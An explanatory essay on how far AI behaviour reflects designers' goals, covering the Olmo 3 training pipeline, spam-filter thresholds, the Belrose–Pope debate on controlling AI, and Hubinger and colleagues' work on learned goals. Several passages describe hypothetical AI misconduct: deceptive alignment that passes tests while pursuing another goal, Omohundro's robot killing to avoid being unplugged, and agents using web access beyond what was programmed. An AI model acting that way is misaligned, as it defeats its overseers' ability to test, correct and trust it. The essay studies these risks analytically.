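# Human agency in the design of AI systems: how far behaviour reflects the designers' goals

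## What people choose and what training sets

People build machine-learning systems such as chat assistants and spam filters by supplying examples and a measure of success, rather than by writing out rules. An algorithm then adjusts the numbers inside a program, called weights, until the program scores well. The program is called a model, and a large chat assistant has billions of weights. People decide nearly everything else in the design but set almost none of the weights by hand, which raises the question of how far the resulting behaviour reflects what they wanted.

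The designers of an AI system are the people and organisations who decide how to build, train, tune, test and release it. Their goal is what they want the system to do, along with the limits they would insist on if asked. Some argue that the system's behaviour still carries out the designers' goals, even in ways they did not foresee or cannot follow, because they keep selecting, tuning and pruning. Opponents reply that training can leave a system with goals nobody chose. Others doubt that there is a single designer's goal to reflect, since so many people and organisations shape a modern system.

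### Objective, data and architecture

Most developers publish little about how they build an assistant, but the Allen Institute for AI published almost everything about one family of models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the work stage by stage. The models have either 7 billion or 32 billion weights. The Think version writes out its reasoning before it answers, and the Instruct version answers directly. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) lists much the same sequence of stages for a newer open model, so the recipe is still current.

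The team first decided that the models should reason over long documents, write code, follow instructions, handle general chat, recall facts and call other software. It also wanted Instruct to give short answers. These aims are part of the designers' goal, but no algorithm can directly adjust a quality like "good at general chat". Designers therefore pick an objective, a measurable quantity that stands in for the goal. In the longest stage of training a language model, the objective is accuracy at predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. This objective only partly matches the goal, since a model that predicted internet text perfectly would reproduce the mistakes and insults in that text as faithfully as the facts. The mismatch also makes specification gaming possible, which means scoring well on the objective in a way the designers would reject.

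Next, the team gathered a pool of about 9.3 trillion tokens from web pages, academic papers, code and encyclopedias, and trained on a mixture of about 5.9 trillion. An algorithm computed the main proportions, based on test tasks that people chose with science, medical knowledge, mathematics and code in mind. The team trained many tiny models, each on a different mixture, and measured how well each one did on the tasks. They then fitted a statistical model to the scores and searched for the mixture with the best predicted average, limiting how often any source could repeat. In the final mixture, code takes up 409 billion tokens, from a pool of only 137 billion, while web text shrank by almost half. The finished base models did better than their predecessors at science, mathematics and code but slightly worse on general knowledge, which Ettinger and colleagues attribute to the emphasis on technical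 material.

The architecture is the layout of the calculation that uses the weights, and people decided nearly all of it. The team used a transformer, the standard design for language models, and fixed its size. To keep running costs down, they limited three out of every four layers to the most recent 4,096 tokens. The resulting structure has places for 32 billion weights, none of which has a useful value before training.

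### How training changes a weight

Gradient descent sets the values of a model's parameters. Google's *Linear regression*, a lesson for beginners, demonstrates this on a model small enough to check by hand. The model predicts a car's miles per gallon from how heavy it is, in thousands of pounds. It multiplies that figure by a number called the weight, then adds a second number, the bias. The training data covers seven cars. The weight and bias both start at zero, so the model first predicts zero miles per gallon for every car. The loss, which is the average squared difference between the predicted and true values, starts at 303.71.

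The algorithm then works out how the loss would respond to a small change in the weight. The answer is a slope, here −119.7, and the minus sign means that raising the weight lowers the loss. The new weight is the old one minus a small step times the slope:

0 − 0.01 × (−119.7) ≈ 1.2

The same procedure moves the bias to 0.34, and the loss drops to 170.84. After five updates, the weight is 3.40 and the loss is 42.17. The weight still has the wrong sign, since heavier cars in the data mostly go fewer miles on a gallon and the best line through the seven points slopes downward. The algorithm adjusts the weight using the slope of the loss, not any knowledge of cars, and it would take many more steps to make the weight negative.

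People chose the seven cars, the squared error, the learning rate of 0.01 and when to stop, but nobody chose 1.2 or 3.40. A companion page of *Linear regression* explains that too low a learning rate makes training slow, while too high a rate makes the weights bounce around the best values without settling. For the 32-billion-weight Olmo model, the team set a peak learning rate of 0.0006 and used about 8 million tokens per update, which comes to more than 600,000 updates over 5.5 trillion tokens. The first stage and its two shorter continuations took about 47 days on up to 1,024 processors.

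Writers use the word "parameter" both for numbers that people choose and for numbers that training sets. When Styger, de Heer Kloots and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are Human Epistemic Agents Not Displaced in Machine Learning Scientific Inquiries?*, put the parameters of leading language models in the hundreds of billions, they mean weights, which training sets. When Johnson and Verdicchio (2017), in *Reframing AI Discourse*, write that people must decide what parameters to put into a program's instructions, they mean values that a person enters, as on a thermostat. Engineers often call this second sort hyperparameters. A plainer word is "setting", meaning a number or option that people choose, such as a learning rate. "Humans choose the parameters" is true only of settings, and an argument that confuses settings with weights will make the designers' control look either total or absent.

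### Tuning, testing, standing instructions and release

A newly trained base model continues text but does not yet behave like an assistant. Making it do so takes tuning, which means changing a trained model's behaviour by training it further, altering its settings or giving it standing instructions. The Olmo team gave Think three further rounds of training. In the first, the algorithm adjusted the weights to imitate about 2.25 million example answers. In the second, it used pairs of answers and adjusted the weights to make the better answer in each pair more probable relative to the worse. The team took the better answer from a large model and the worse one from a much smaller model of the same family, rather than having people rank each pair. They reasoned that a clear contrast matters more than the quality of either answer. The last round was reinforcement learning, in which the model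 produces answers, a checking program or a judging model scores them, and the algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely.

The team later extended that last round from 750 steps to 2,300. The score rose by 20 points on one test of following precise instructions but fell by 5 on a test of general chat. Performance was still rising when the team ran out of computing capacity and stopped, so the final weights depended partly on the computing budget.

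People use judgement to choose the test questions and the scoring rule, and a computer calculates the scores. For the base model, the team assembled 43 tasks, threw out tests whose results were mostly noise, and set four aside to avoid fitting the model to the tests used to evaluate it. The team also decided to average the weights of separately trained versions where the average scored better. The Think model from the first tuning round is an average of two versions, so some of its weights come from that calculation and match neither version.

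An organisation that offers an assistant to the public usually adds standing instructions after training, in a text placed before every conversation. These might tell the system to answer briefly or avoid certain subjects. The weights don't change, and the system runs the same calculation on a longer input. Behaviour can also be changed at this stage through settings such as temperature, which governs how often the system picks a less probable next word. The Olmo team tested its tuned models at a temperature of 0.6, but whoever operates the model can choose another value.

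Of all the steps, release depends most fully on human choice. Test scores can inform the decision, but no algorithm has to make it. The Allen Institute published the weights, data, code and intermediate versions, so outsiders can continue the tuning and become designers too. Styger and colleagues point out that many other organisations allow only limited access through their own interfaces.

### When a setting carries a value judgement

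Choosing a learning rate is mostly a technical matter, but other settings depend on a judgement about whose inconvenience counts. Spam filtering is a clear early example. In *Learning to Filter Spam E-Mail*, a workshop paper of 2000, Androutsopoulos, Paliouras and colleagues trained filters on 2,893 messages, of which 481 were spam. One filter used how often particular words appeared in spam and in legitimate mail to estimate the probability that a new message was spam. Someone still has to decide how high that probability must be before a message is blocked.

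Call the estimate p, the cost of blocking a good message C_wrong, and the cost of letting spam through C_miss. Blocking has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_wrong, because the message is good with probability 1 − p. Letting it through has an expected cost of p × C_miss. Blocking is the cheaper mistake to risk when

p > C_wrong / (C_wrong + C_miss)

The threshold is 0.9 with costs of 9 and 1, and 0.5 with equal costs. The weights, in this case the word frequencies, and the estimate for each message are the same in both cases. A message with an estimate of 0.6 gets through only under the higher threshold.

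Androutsopoulos and colleagues tied each ratio to what happens to a blocked message. If the filter only flags suspicious mail, the two errors are about equally bad. If it returns the message with an apology and asks the sender to try a private address, they suggested a ratio of 9 to 1, counting the sender's extra work as well as the recipient's. If it deletes the message unseen, they thought 999 to 1 reasonable, which puts the threshold at 0.999. *An evaluation of Naive Bayesian anti-spam filtering* found this kind of filter consistently helpful at the two lower ratios but not viable at 999 to 1.

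The rule depends on accurate probabilities. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, recommends training a classifier on the data as they stand, then working out decisions from its probability estimates and the costs. But he notes that word-counting filters tend to give estimates too close to 0 or 1, and for those he advises finding the threshold by experiment. His costs can include wasted time or the severity of an illness as well as money. The default threshold in scikit-learn, a widely used programming library, is 0.5, and scikit-learn's *Post-tuning the decision threshold for cost-sensitive learning* warns that this is most likely not the best value for the task at hand. Keeping the default is still a judgement about costs, because by the formula above it amounts to treating both errors as equally bad.

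### Four things people prune

Pruning means removing what the designers do not want, and it can apply to training data, candidate models, outputs or weights.

Developers prune data before training on it. The Olmo team started with 252.6 billion web documents and cut them to 38.8 billion by filtering out spam, adult content, repetitive text and languages other than English, then removed duplicates. Filters can reflect judgements about politics as well as spam. The team also discarded example answers for tuning if their reasoning reflected "Chinese political values".

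Pruning candidate models means training several complete versions and dropping most of them. For the first tuning round of the 32-billion-weight model, Ettinger and colleagues tried four learning rates in parallel, compared the results on their tests, and then gave the promising versions "vibe tests", a series of informal questions.

Pruning outputs means having a model produce more answers than needed and discarding the bad ones. For programming exercises, the team had another developer's model write up to 16 answers to each problem and trained Olmo only on those that passed automatic tests. A filter in a finished product also prunes outputs when it stops an unacceptable reply before the user sees it.

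Pruning removes parts of a trained model. In a neural network, engineers delete weights that seem to contribute little. Pruning was used earlier on decision trees, which sort cases by a series of questions. An algorithm grows the tree and then cuts branches off. Elkan describes how, when one kind of case is rare, a standard method often cuts the tree back to a single node that gives every case the common label. Such a tree is useless if missing the rare case is the more serious mistake.

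### Three claims inside one

The statement that a system's behaviour reflects its designers' goals contains three claims, and a person can accept any of them without accepting the others.

Johnson and Verdicchio hold that whatever drives an artefact's operation can always be traced to a human designer's choice. For Olmo, people chose the list of wanted abilities, the test tasks and how answers were scored. But these choices are only what went into making the model, and weights that score well on an objective may not serve the designers' goal behind it.

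A separate claim is that an AI system may reach its goal in ways people don't expect or can't understand. Johnson and Verdicchio include this in their definition of the field as the design of artefacts that reach a goal although no programmer has fully specified their course of action. Their main example is a share-trading program whose exact purchases depend on market data that arrive while it runs. People wrote that program's criteria for a good purchase. In a chat assistant, training computes even the nearest equivalent to those criteria, so more about the system can surprise its designers.

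The remaining claim is that selection keeps human choice central. The filters, trial runs and discarded versions of Olmo are evidence that people select a great deal. But models from Alibaba and DeepSeek wrote many of the example answers they selected from, and an OpenAI model wrote the automatic tests used to choose which programming answers to keep. Styger and colleagues observe that researchers who build on other developers' models accept those developers' design decisions "by proxy", including their value judgements.

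## The view that AI behaviour is the designers' doing

The view that a machine only carries out its makers' intentions is older than machine learning. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, published in *Science* in May 1960, the mathematician Norbert Wiener rejected the assumption that a machine can produce only what people put into it. Arthur Samuel, who worked on machine learning at IBM, replied in the same journal that September.

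Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reprints the main sentences of Samuel's reply. He wrote that a machine has no will and that, barring rare malfunctions, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". In his view, the intentions a machine seems to show are either those the programmer specified in advance or subsidiary ones derived from them by the programmer's rules. Samuel thought that anyone who denied this had to either believe in magic or accept that human will is an illusion.

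Samuel had good reason to allow for subsidiary intentions, because his checkers program played better than he did. *Will the computer outwit man?* (Burck, 1964) describes how he stored a model of the board in a computer and had the program look ahead at the opponent's possible replies. One routine recorded past positions and how they turned out, and another improved how the program appraised positions. Samuel attributed its wins to memory, accuracy and speed, which let it do in seconds an analysis that would take a person years. He did not choose the winning moves, but on his account they still came from his instructions.

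Samuel expected people to write programs that would modify their own rules, program other machines and even design more powerful ones. But he insisted that none of this would happen until people had shown the machines how to proceed. He acknowledged one apparent exception, a machine as complex as the brain that acted independently of people. Burck connected that possibility with devices such as the Perceptron, an early neural network whose connections grew stronger after successful responses. Samuel thought anyone building a reasonable copy of the brain was about as likely as every American having a heart attack on the same night.

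Today's language models descend from devices like the Perceptron, though they are far from being copies of the brain. This matters because Samuel's argument depends on the programmer having specified the rules that lead from the original intention to the subsidiary one. In a language model, people write the rules for how training adjusts the weights, but not the rules for getting from a question to an answer.

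Samuel kept to his position in *Artificial Intelligence* (1962), calling the field neither a myth nor a threat to man. Nearly twenty years later, in comments on an earlier paper by Wiener, Samuel (1981) agreed with Wiener's 1952 remark that the danger of machines lies in "our own stupidities and shortcomings" and not in any independent will. In one draft of the comments, he also complained that people who followed Wiener's point of view were "flaying the computer for man's failings". On this view, machines may be unsafe, but people are at fault when a machine goes wrong.

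### How a machine under control can still surprise people

Samuel did not explain in his reply how a machine can follow its programmer's intentions and still do things nobody expected. Johnson and Verdicchio answer by explaining what engineers mean when they call a machine "autonomous". In their example, a share-trading program is meant to buy from the best company, but two companies may tie. The designers can have the program ask its user to choose, or have it break the tie itself by taking the first company in alphabetical order, the oldest, the newest, or one chosen by a random number.

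The version of the trading program that breaks its own ties looks more autonomous, but working without human help isn't enough for autonomy, since a program that prints the first hundred prime numbers needs no help either. The programmer fixes every step of the prime-number program in advance, whereas the trading program's purchases depend on data that arrive while it runs. Johnson and Verdicchio consider a machine autonomous to the extent that conditions around it determine what it does as it runs, without human intervention. Sensors and moving parts can increase this autonomy. A garden sprinkler on a timer needs its owner to switch it off after heavy rain, but one with a moisture sensor does not, and a robot on wheels could look after every garden in the area.

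Autonomy of this kind makes a machine harder to predict, largely because people stop watching it. If the watering robot is gone, its owner can guess that it is in someone else's garden but not whose. Johnson and Verdicchio trace all such unpredictability to things people don't know. Someone who knew the trading program's criteria and the state of every company on the market could work out what it would buy. If the program breaks ties with a random number, that person would also need the random number generator's formula and the exact millisecond at which it started. Only a generator that relies on quantum events, such as which way a photon goes at a half-mirror, is impossible to predict.

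Even when an AI system's behaviour is partly random, the randomness is there because people chose to include it. In a Google experiment that Johnson and Verdicchio describe, software added small random changes to the movements of robotic arms learning to open a door, and stored the movements that worked best. Rehak (2025), in *AI Narrative Breakdown*, makes the same point about ChatGPT, whose answers vary because its developers deliberately built in random parameters.

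This explanation works better for the trading program than for a chat assistant. A developer who has the user's question, every weight and the random numbers still has no practical way to foresee the assistant's answer except to run the model. A person can't apply billions of numbers as a rule, the way they could apply the trading program's criteria.

Johnson and Verdicchio also argue that designers set limits on a machine's unpredictability. Designers decide what kind of input it can receive, for instance by fitting a temperature or light sensor. They also decide what it can do, because its actions are limited by its actuators, the parts that act on the world, and the operations that control them. Although nobody can predict the path of a Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, it predictably won't fly or climb the walls. Nor will it ever compute the square root of 2 if its code contains no operation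 for doing so.

They think learning does not remove these limits. They imagine a Roomba with a camera that learns from its owner's complaints to leave Lego on the floor, which changes only how it cleans. Their hardest case is a Microsoft program that learned racial slurs from Twitter users and repeated them until the company took it offline. They reply that only the content of its tweets was unpredictable. It did not learn new kinds of action, such as using internet banking, and they say the designers might have prevented the slurs by testing for them or by watching the program more closely at the start.

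### Tracing goals back to people

Johnson and Verdicchio use the term "sociotechnical blindness" for a failure to see the people and decisions behind an AI system. Somebody has to choose which research to fund, what hardware to connect, where to use the result and who will monitor it. Johnson and Verdicchio argue that people can forget this, and they therefore count the people and institutions involved as part of the AI system, along with the machine.

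Johnson and Verdicchio's main target is a thought experiment by the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, in which a chess-playing robot kills the person who tries to unplug it because its goal gives no weight to avoiding murder. They argue that the robot's goal must trace back to a human designer's choice, whether a programmer supplied it directly or it came through a chain of other machines. The robot would also need something like a gun or an arm that could hold a knife, along with software to control it, and people would have had to build those in.

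They write that the instruction to pull a trigger must be in the robot's memory, but concede that it could have got there "indirectly by means of machine learning". In that case, no person wrote the instruction, and perhaps no person knows about it. It can still be traced to the people who chose the training that produced it. But a typing error in a program can also be traced to the programmer, and nobody would say that the error reflects the programmer's goal.

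Popa (2021), in *Human Goals are Constitutive of Agency in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, addresses goals more directly. Her example is software that uses machine learning to monitor a person's mental health. It can recognise warning signs that nobody listed for it and respond by suggesting a helpline. When the information is ambiguous, it may overestimate the risk of self-harm as a precaution. The system can set itself the sub-goal of getting this user to seek help now, but this serves the larger goal of improving the user's well-being, which came from the designers. Popa says that the software's workings alone can't explain why it overestimates, but that the caution makes sense once we know the designers wanted to encourage people to seek help.

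Popa contrasts this with animals, whose goals of survival and reproduction don't depend on anyone's plans. Even if scientists made artificial organisms that could reproduce, the offspring would exist because the scientists needed them for their research, perhaps because breeding them cost less than building each generation from scratch. Popa accepts that AI systems have a minimal kind of agency, which requires only a distinct system that does something by itself according to a goal or norm, but she denies that they are moral agents. She also cites a 2019 review which found that most of the autonomous systems then available did not identify their own goals, though it predates today's chat assistants.

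Rehak reaches a similar conclusion about goals but denies that AI systems have any meaningful agency. To him, agency requires an intention of one's own, an internal representation of the situation and a moment of conscious decision. He points out that engineers first used "autonomous" for machines with more flexibility about means than a conveyor belt or an assembly-line robot, though people still had to set the goals and rules. He also observes that when a system fails to serve its purpose, its makers and operators modify it, as they would any other tool.

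The disagreement over agency makes little difference here, because both arguments depend on where the goals come from. Popa's monitor illustrates the assumption behind both. If the designers set a low threshold for raising the alarm, much as the operator of a spam filter can set a high one for blocking mail, the extra caution is fully their doing. But if the training examples happened to contain too many people in crisis, and the model learned to overestimate risk as a result, nobody intended the caution, even though the user sees the same behaviour and it may serve the same purpose. Finding a human goal that the behaviour would serve is therefore not enough to tell the two cases apart, and one has to look at how the system acquired the behaviour.

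Rehak avoids this difficulty by claiming that, short of artificial general intelligence, the results of all AI systems come primarily from design decisions, "including random factors or errors". He likewise explains the sudden crashes caused by high-speed trading programs as complex randomness or error without any intention. He may well be right about the crashes. But if errors count as design decisions, every possible behaviour is the designers' doing, and the claim gives no reason to expect a system to do what they want.

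### Reading and changing every weight

Another defence of the view starts from what developers can do to a model after they have built it. Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope made this case in a 2023 essay, *AI is easy to control*. They were writing about the risk that future AI will cause human extinction, which they put at about 1%, but their reasons apply to the designers' control in general. Byrnes (2023) quotes the essay at length and criticises it in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*.

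Belrose and Pope compare training an AI with raising a child. Parents can offer examples, rewards and punishments, but they can't see or adjust the connections in a child's brain, so a lesson may have the opposite of its intended effect. An AI is a "white box": developers can read and change everything inside it, so an algorithm can calculate which changes to the weights would produce the behaviour they want. Developers also control everything the system sees. They can test it in many simulated situations, with and without a given change, and reset its memory each time so that it can't adapt to the experiment.

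They expect this control to last even if AI becomes more capable than people, because they think each generation of controllable systems can help control the next. They also think training would tend to remove a hidden plan to harm people, because the parts of the network that held the plan could do more useful work.

The philosophical arguments trace a behaviour back to a human choice, which shows only that people helped cause it. If people can also change the behaviour, leaving it alone is a kind of choice too. But the method that Belrose and Pope describe, gradient descent, needs a measure of the behaviour people want. If that measure doesn't fully match the designers' goal, gradient descent will calculate precise changes towards the wrong behaviour.

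Developers also have to know what needs changing. Byrnes proposes that everyone stop arguing over the term "white box" and accept two facts. The first is that developers can see every weight and run gradient descent on all of them, which nobody can do even with a mouse's brain. The second is that if a language model reliably answers "apple", finding a satisfying explanation of why it didn't answer "banana" might take decades of work. Aircraft designers, by contrast, can usually explain an odd tendency in a plane quite quickly. *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”* likewise calls access to the weights a reason for hope, but says there is a "huge gap" between having them and understanding them.

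Byrnes's main objection is that the essay applies only to systems trained roughly like the language models of the time. He expects powerful AI to work more like a brain and to keep changing its own weights as it solves problems. Test results for such a system would become open to question as soon as it learned something new, even from the day's news. Controlling what it sees would also be less effective if it could work out something important just by thinking. Byrnes says that if future AI does resemble language models, he finds many of the essay's optimistic claims plausible, but also some pessimistic claims.

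In the comments under Byrnes's post, Belrose denied that the arguments depend on language models. She wrote that they hold as long as developers shape a system by directly optimising its internals, and that experimenters can include the continued learning in their tests. Such learning is less stable, but she saw no reason to expect the instability to damage control much more than ability without anyone noticing during testing. Another commenter, Kaj Sotala, thought that if you had observed a person closely for a year, you would still know a great deal about them after they read a newspaper. Byrnes answered that the better comparison is with how people's values change over years, because he expects employers to want general-purpose systems that learn most of a job while doing it.

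Developers can settle part of this dispute by measuring how much a system's behaviour drifts as it learns. The claim about successive generations is harder to check. In the same discussion, Ryan Greenblatt accepted it on the condition that each generation can make sure the next one shares its aims in a strong sense. The claim would fail if developers could only put safeguards around systems that did not share those aims, because such systems might turn against people once their tasks became too hard to oversee. Sam Marks agreed and asked Belrose and Pope for a concrete proposal.

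### The argument in five premises

These writers would not all put it in the same way, but together they support an argument with five premises:

1. People choose what goes into an AI system, including its objective, data, architecture and settings.
2. Those choices, together with the inputs and random numbers that arrive at run time, determine everything the system does.
3. Any goal the system seems to pursue is one that people gave it, or a sub-goal that serves one.
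4. Sensors and actuators limit what the system can do, and people choose them.
5. People can test the system, change any part of it and hold back its release until they are satisfied.

Therefore, the system's behaviour carries out its designers' goals, even when it surprises them.

Premise 1 is true if approving a procedure counts as choosing. Nobody read all the text Olmo was trained on. The team chose what kind of text the model would learn from through its filters and test tasks, but these could still let in documents that the designers would have thrown out if they had seen them.

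Premise 2 is the safest of the five premises, but it proves the least. People's choices fully determined the result in the miles-per-gallon model, yet after five updates it predicted that heavier cars go further on a gallon, which nobody wanted. The designers could fix this by training for longer, but only because they already knew that heavier cars go less far.

The conclusion depends most on premise 3. That premise holds for the trading program, whose criteria were written by hand, and for Samuel's checkers program, whose objective, winning, was exactly what he wanted. A chat assistant has no such simple objective. Training gives it whatever scored well, which may be the designers' goal or something else that led to the same answers during training. Popa and Rehak show that people set the objective, but they need evidence about training to draw conclusions from this about the trained system's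 goals. People who hold that training can produce goals nobody chose reject premise 3, but they can accept nearly everything else on the list.

As for premise 5, developers do have these powers, but they don't always use them fully. The Olmo team stopped its last round of training because it lacked computing capacity, not because it was satisfied. Microsoft could have tested its Twitter program for slurs but didn't do it well enough. Byrnes argues more generally that even an easy technical method of control does no good if people fail to apply it, and he expects competition to be one reason they might. Behaviour that designers examined and chose to keep is theirs in a strong sense, but it is much less clear that this is true of behaviour they could have found and never looked for.

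### When the actuator is a computer

Premise 4 is most plausible for the Roomba. A buyer can see that it rolls on wheels and can't fly. It can move in only a few ways, and nothing it learns can add to them, so someone who understands very little about its software can still be sure about what it won't do.

The text a language model produces in a chat window only reaches a reader. But developers can also send the text to a web browser or to a command line, where a computer carries out typed instructions. The model then becomes an agent that can visit websites and run programs, including programs it has just written. Johnson and Verdicchio's test is to look through the code for an operation that computes the square root of 2. An agent's own code may contain no such operation, but the agent can write a line that performs it. Internet banking is no longer a reliable example either. The Twitter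 program had no means of reaching a bank, but an agent with a browser and a saved password could log in without anyone having programmed that action.

The agent can still produce only text, but this reveals very little about what it might do, because a general-purpose computer can run any program that fits in its memory. The practical limits now lie outside the model, in the permissions on its account, the rules of the network and the security of the sites it visits. The designers choose some of these, but they don't choose the weaknesses in another company's website. The limit on input also gets weaker, because the designers let the agent read web pages written by strangers.

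The best reply is that someone chose to give the agent this access. Johnson and Verdicchio make a similar point about the chess robot. They argue that a designer would be irresponsible to give it the sensors and actuators to kill, knowing that it would play on even if a person died as a result. An agent's developers could keep its computer off the internet, allow it a short list of websites, or require a person to approve every payment. Choosing these settings, like choosing the threshold of a spam filter, means weighing one kind of drawback against another. A tightly restricted agent is closer to the Roomba, so designers who lose the protection of the actuator limit have often given it up to make a more useful product.

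That reply shows that the designers chose the range of things the agent could do, including some they would not like. It doesn't explain why the agent did one of those things rather than another. If a company gives a new employee keys to the building and the employee steals a laptop, the company took the risk, but we explain the theft by what the employee wanted. People who hold that machines have no intentions of their own can't explain an agent's behaviour that way. They have to explain it by the designers' intentions, so they need premise 3 to be true of the agent. The decision to give the agent internet access is no evidence that premise 3 is true of it.

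## The view that training produces goals nobody chose

Wiener based his warning partly on IBM's checkers program, though Samuel, who wrote it, drew the opposite conclusion. The simplest game-playing programs give every factor, such as the number of pieces or how freely they can move, a fixed weight. A learning program periodically reviews its past games and works out which weighting fits the wins better than the losses. Wiener reported that a checkers program needed 10 to 20 hours of play and instruction to overtake its programmer. People still chose the list of factors, but nobody chose the new weighting, and opponents found the play original. In his view such machines "escape from the completely effective control of the man who has made them".

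Wiener accepted that people might eventually be able to work out any machine's behaviour, but the explanation could arrive years after the machine had acted. An off switch is little use to an operator who doesn't know when to press it. Wiener compared the operator to a patient with locomotor ataxia, who has healthy muscles but can't stand up because his body doesn't tell him what position he is in. The comparison also fits the dispute over Belrose and Pope's essay, in which Byrnes complains that developers can change every weight but can't tell what state the model is in.

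Most of Wiener's other examples involve a different failure, in which someone supplies the wrong purpose. A bottle factory programmed for maximum output bankrupts its owner with unsaleable stock. A machine trained on war games wins on points but sacrifices the country, because the rules of the game don't match what the country wants. In W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death. Samuel could have accepted all of this, since the factory made bottles because someone had ordered it to. The modern view also holds that a system can end up with the wrong goal even when its designers have picked the right objective.

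### Grown more than built

Chris Olah, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic who studies how neural networks work internally, often says that generative AI systems are "grown more than they are built". *The Urgency of Interpretability*, an April 2025 essay by his colleague Dario Amodei, compares the process to growing a plant. A gardener chooses the species, water, sunlight and trellis, which roughly determine where the plant grows but not its exact shape. Developers likewise set the conditions for training, and the mechanisms inside the model emerge from those conditions.

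This is a claim about mechanisms, and it doesn't yet show anything about goals. Designers can get the behaviour they wanted from a system without being able to explain every detail of how the system produces it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, take this view in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They call AI systems "grown, not crafted", and compare developers to parents, who know how to make a baby but have hardly any idea how its DNA will affect its behaviour. In a review of the book, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, Kraus (2025) explains that they are worried about hypothetical future systems that could outthink all of humanity, not today's chatbots.

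Yudkowsky and Soares begin their argument about goals with the chess engine Stockfish, which defends its pieces, lays traps and wins. They call this "wanting" to win, without suggesting that Stockfish feels anything. Training rewards success, and behaving as if one wants something is a reliable way to succeed, so they expect training to produce wants. But Stockfish "wants" exactly what its makers wanted, so their conclusion also requires a reason to think the wants will be the wrong ones.

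### How training can settle on the wrong goal

In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) gave a detailed reason to think training could produce goals nobody chose. They distinguish what a system is optimised to do from what it optimises for. A bottle cap is optimised to keep water in, because a person searched through possible shapes to find one that does, but the cap itself searches for nothing. Most image classifiers don't search either. But training might produce a network that does, by comparing possible plans and picking the ones that score highest on some internal standard. Hubinger and colleagues call that standard the mesa-objective, though a plainer name is a learned goal. Programmers write the training objective, but the learned goal is whatever internal standard happened to perform well in training.

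The argument for goals nobody chose then has four premises:

1. Training scores what a system does, not why it does it.
2. Many different internal policies, or rules for getting from a situation to an action, would produce the same behaviour on every training case.
3. No designer picks which of these policies training finds.
4. Policies that agree in training can come apart in new situations.

If all four are true, a system can do everything its designers ask in training and later pursue something they never asked for.

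Hubinger and colleagues illustrate this with a system that learns to find its way through mazes. Its reward is 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise, but every door in the training mazes is red. The policies of going to doors and going to red things therefore earn the same reward in training. They lead to different behaviour only when the system encounters a blue door, or a red object that isn't a door.

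A model with two weights is enough to show how training might settle on one policy or the other. Suppose it scores each object by the formula

score = a × door + b × red

where "door" and "red" are 1 if the object has that property and 0 if it doesn't. The model heads for whatever scores highest. Training asks for a score of 1 for a red door and 0 for a grey wall, and any two weights that add up to 1 achieve this perfectly. The squared error on the red door is (a + b − 1)², which has the same slope for both weights, so gradient descent always changes them by the same amount. If one weight starts 0.2 ahead of the other, it finishes 0.2 ahead.

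| Object | Model 1: starts at a = 0.2, b = 0; ends at a = 0.6, b = 0.4 | Model 2: starts at a = 0, b = 0.2; ends at a = 0.4, b = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Red door (training) | 1 | 1 |
| Grey wall (training) | 0 | 0 |
| Blue door (new) | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Red vase (new) | 0.4 | 0.6 |

In this example, two models have indistinguishable training scores, but when faced with a blue door and a red vase, one goes to the door and the other to the vase. Developers normally start a network's weights at small random numbers, and here those numbers determine which object the model goes to.

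The designers' objective was correct here, since it rewarded reaching a door and they wanted the model to reach doors. The problem was that colour and shape always went together in the mazes. Adding one blue door with a target of 1 and one red vase with a target of 0 fixes this, because a = 1 and b = 0 is then the only perfect answer. The designers have to notice the pattern before they can fix it, which is easy with two properties. But in the text used to train a chat assistant, a huge number of properties go together, and nobody can list them all.

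Belrose and Pope expected training to replace hidden plans with more useful work, but this would not remove a goal of going for red things, because doing so is useful in every training maze.

A two-weight formula has no goals in any interesting sense, though. It shows that training can leave the policy undecided, but not that training will produce a system that plans. Hubinger and colleagues concede that the conditions under which training produces such a system are "very poorly understood". Experimenters have since trained game-playing agents that skilfully pursue the wrong thing once their surroundings change, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation. Premise 3 also needs qualifying, because designers can make some policies more likely even though they don't pick the policy. The data, the architecture and the training algorithm affect which policies are easier to learn.

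Hubinger and colleagues worry most about what they call deceptive alignment, in which a system with a goal other than the training objective might learn enough about that objective to score well on it as a means to its own goal. Adding more test cases would not help, because such a system would behave well on any test it recognised as one. Amodei compares looking for deceit in a model's outward behaviour to asking someone whether they are a terrorist. In April 2025 he wrote that nobody had seen solid evidence of deception or power-seeking in truly real-world conditions, only in somewhat artificial experiments. Some people found the theoretical argument compelling and others found it laughable, and he sympathised with both.

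### What evolution can and cannot show

Hubinger and colleagues, like Yudkowsky and Soares, rely on a comparison with human evolution. Natural selection favours organisms that pass on their genes, yet few people care how common their genes are, and many decide not to have children. People also crave ice cream and Doritos, which their early ancestors never ate. Millions of years of selection for passing on genes produced creatures that want other things, and the difference became obvious once their surroundings changed.

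Hubinger and colleagues offer this as an "evocative analogy" and, to some extent, as proof that such a mismatch can exist, but they say they don't expect it to survive intense scrutiny. It works as an existence proof because one case is enough, but it can't show how often a mismatch will occur in a process that people run on purpose.

Kraus presses this difference, pointing out that no engineer oversaw evolution, paused it to check progress, introduced test cases or made changes. Nor did evolution have to produce something that customers would pay for and the law would allow. Dog breeding may be a fairer comparison, since breeders decide which animals reproduce and can see the results. Dogs mostly suit the people who bred them, but some border collies chase bicycles because breeders selected their ancestors for how they behaved around sheep. An owner can see the problem and correct it, so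 supervision helps a great deal with failures that someone can see.

Yudkowsky and Soares reply that developers can't safely observe the failure that matters most. They argue that an AI that people can test safely is working "under a different regime" from one that could kill everyone, and that relying on the tests would be like expecting a spacecraft to survive near Mars because it survived on Earth. Kraus answers that they never explain why there should be such a clean break. If abilities grow gradually, developers can keep correcting the system. For existing systems, however, the argument doesn't depend on a break. The two models in the maze behave differently at the first blue door, and designers can leave out blue doors even when nobody is in danger.

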